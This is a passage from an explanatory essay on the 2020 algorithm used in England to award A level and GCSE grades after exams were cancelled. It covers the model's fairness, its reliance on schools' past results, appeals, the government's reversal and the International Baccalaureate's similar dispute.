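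Grades can preserve existing gaps between groups without meeting any of the usual group criteria. The 2020 grades didn't satisfy demographic parity, and neither had the exams. Nobody can check equal opportunity or equalized odds for 2020, because that would require knowing what grade each student would have earned. The nearest thing to a test of calibration compared predicted and actual 2019 results at schools with different intakes. In GCSE English language, the predictions would have underestimated the share of passes at grade 4 or above by 0.8 percentage points at a school with 10 points more girls than average. The largest such error in the other subjects tested was 1.6 points, so the predictions for whole schools were about equally good whatever their intake.

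Errors about individual students can still cancel out in group figures, as they would if Maya lost an A and a weaker student elsewhere gained one. The comparison with earlier years also assumes that the gaps in those years were acceptable. Someone who thinks unequal schooling caused those gaps would say that the model extended an existing injustice to the 2020 students.

### Was a school's history a proper ground?

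In effect, the model gave each school a quota of every grade and filled the quotas in the order the school had ranked its students. If students count as alike when their work is equally good, many who were alike got different grades. Examples include Maya and a student with equally good work at a stronger school, and two students at the same school who took different subjects, one in a class of 4 and the other in a class of 40. Teachers also had to rank students when they couldn't say whose work was better, and a grade boundary could fall between those students.

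Ofqual had a serious argument for using schools' past results, and it was partly about fairness to individuals. Teachers at one school might give a B for work that earned an A at another, and there had been no time to train them to a common standard. If everyone received their teacher's grade, a student with a strict teacher would lose out to an equally good student with a generous one. Past results were the best evidence available of how far a school's grades could be trusted.

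But this argument supports using a school's past results to check its grades, not to set them. Ofqual considered giving more weight to teachers' grades and correcting them only where the statistics suggested a problem. It rejected this because the differences between generous and strict schools would remain and national results would rise too much. In its consultation, 54% of respondents agreed.

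The purpose of a grade also matters. A grade used as a prediction can reasonably draw on anything that makes it more accurate, including the student's school. But a certificate is meant to show a university or employer what this student knows, and the results of people who left the school two years earlier are no evidence of that. A level grades had always been certificates, earned in an exam that Maya could have used to prove the prediction wrong. In 2020 they became predictions, though they were still called A level grades. The appeal to individual justice seems strongest here.

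Improving schools had a similar complaint. Ofqual did not project past trends forward because few schools had any. Only 0.8% had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason to leave trends out of a model used for every school, but it doesn't help students at the few schools that had improved.

### What an appeal could put right

Students couldn't appeal for themselves or challenge how their teachers had ranked them, and some class teachers never saw the final ranking. A school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or made a mistake in the process. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also let schools argue that past results were a poor guide to their 2020 students.

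That last ground suits Maya. Her school could point to her GCSE results and marked work, and an exam board could give her the A without taking one from anyone else. A student in the middle of the class who got a C instead of a B would have a much weaker case, because the main evidence would often be the teacher's opinion, which the model was designed to override. Appeals can help a few exceptional students when the system is otherwise sound, but they can't do much if it is wrong about a large number of ordinary ones. The model had lowered about 281,000 grades, so if schools had appealed against a tenth of them, the boards would have had about 28,000 cases to decide in the weeks before university terms began.

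Two days before results day, the government promised that students could use their mock exam results on appeal. Schools had set and marked their mocks in different ways, so using them would have brought back the inconsistency the model was meant to remove. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

Students could also sit an exam in the autumn. This was the only remedy that let them show directly what they knew, but the results would come after most courses had started, and many students would have had little teaching since March.

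### The withdrawal, and who gained from it

Students received their grades on 13 August, and protests began almost at once. Ofqual had withheld the model's precise details until then so that schools couldn't work out their results early, according to its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020). As a result, schools also couldn't check how the model would affect their own students. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades. Lawyers had threatened to challenge the grades under equality and data protection law, but no court had to rule on them.

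Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student then kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Teachers had given an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, and the model had raised only 2.2% of grades. The final share of these top grades must therefore have been between 37.7% and 39.9%, up from 25.2% a year earlier.

The students who gained were those whose grades the model had lowered, mostly in large classes and popular subjects. Most music students already had their teachers' grades, so they had little to gain. The change therefore removed one arbitrary difference, because class size no longer determined whether a student received the teacher's grade or the model's.

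It brought back another, because some schools had used their past results to hold down their teachers' grades before submitting them, while others had submitted the teachers' first judgements unchanged. If Maya's school had been cautious, it might have submitted a B for her, and she would have kept that B while students at less cautious schools moved up. People who had taken their exams in 2019 were also at a disadvantage if they were competing with the 2020 students for the same places or jobs.

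I would still have withdrawn the grades. The generous grades also harmed other people, mostly by making a good grade less valuable. But the model could deny a student a university place because of other people's results. A better choice in April would have been to use schools' past results to find suspicious sets of grades and then check samples of students' work, although that would have been a huge task with schools closed.

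### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which offers a diploma in schools around the world, also cancelled its exams in 2020. It calculated grades from students' coursework, their teachers' predictions and data about each school. Unlike Ofqual, it had coursework that its own examiners could mark, so it had some comparable evidence about each student. In England, many A levels had no coursework, and the exam boards hadn't checked the coursework marks for those that did.

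Having individual evidence made the IB's method easier to defend but didn't prevent a similar dispute. When the IB issued its results in July, many students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted and couldn't tell how much their school's record had counted. Students objected to being graded partly on that record, and so did Norway's data protection authority. On 17 August, the same day as the reversal in England, the IB announced revised grades, raising some and lowering none.

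### Later evaluations

The grade inflation took three years to undo. Ofqual's *Equalities analysis interactive report*, which covers results up to 2025, says grading returned to its pre-pandemic standard in summer 2023.

Ofqual published its main evaluations of the 2020 grades by student group later that year. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison with the 2018 and 2019 results. Education Business' *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (2020) adds that the abandoned grades would have followed earlier patterns between groups more closely than the final grades did, although the differences were small. This is weak evidence that the abandoned grades were fairer, because Ofqual had built the model that produced them to reproduce earlier results.

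The same research suggested that generous teachers may have given disproportionately high grades to about 6,300 GCSE entries, mostly from private schools, according to TeachingTimes' *Student level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020). These were about one in 760 of the year's GCSE entries, too few to have much effect on a national comparison of rich and poor students.
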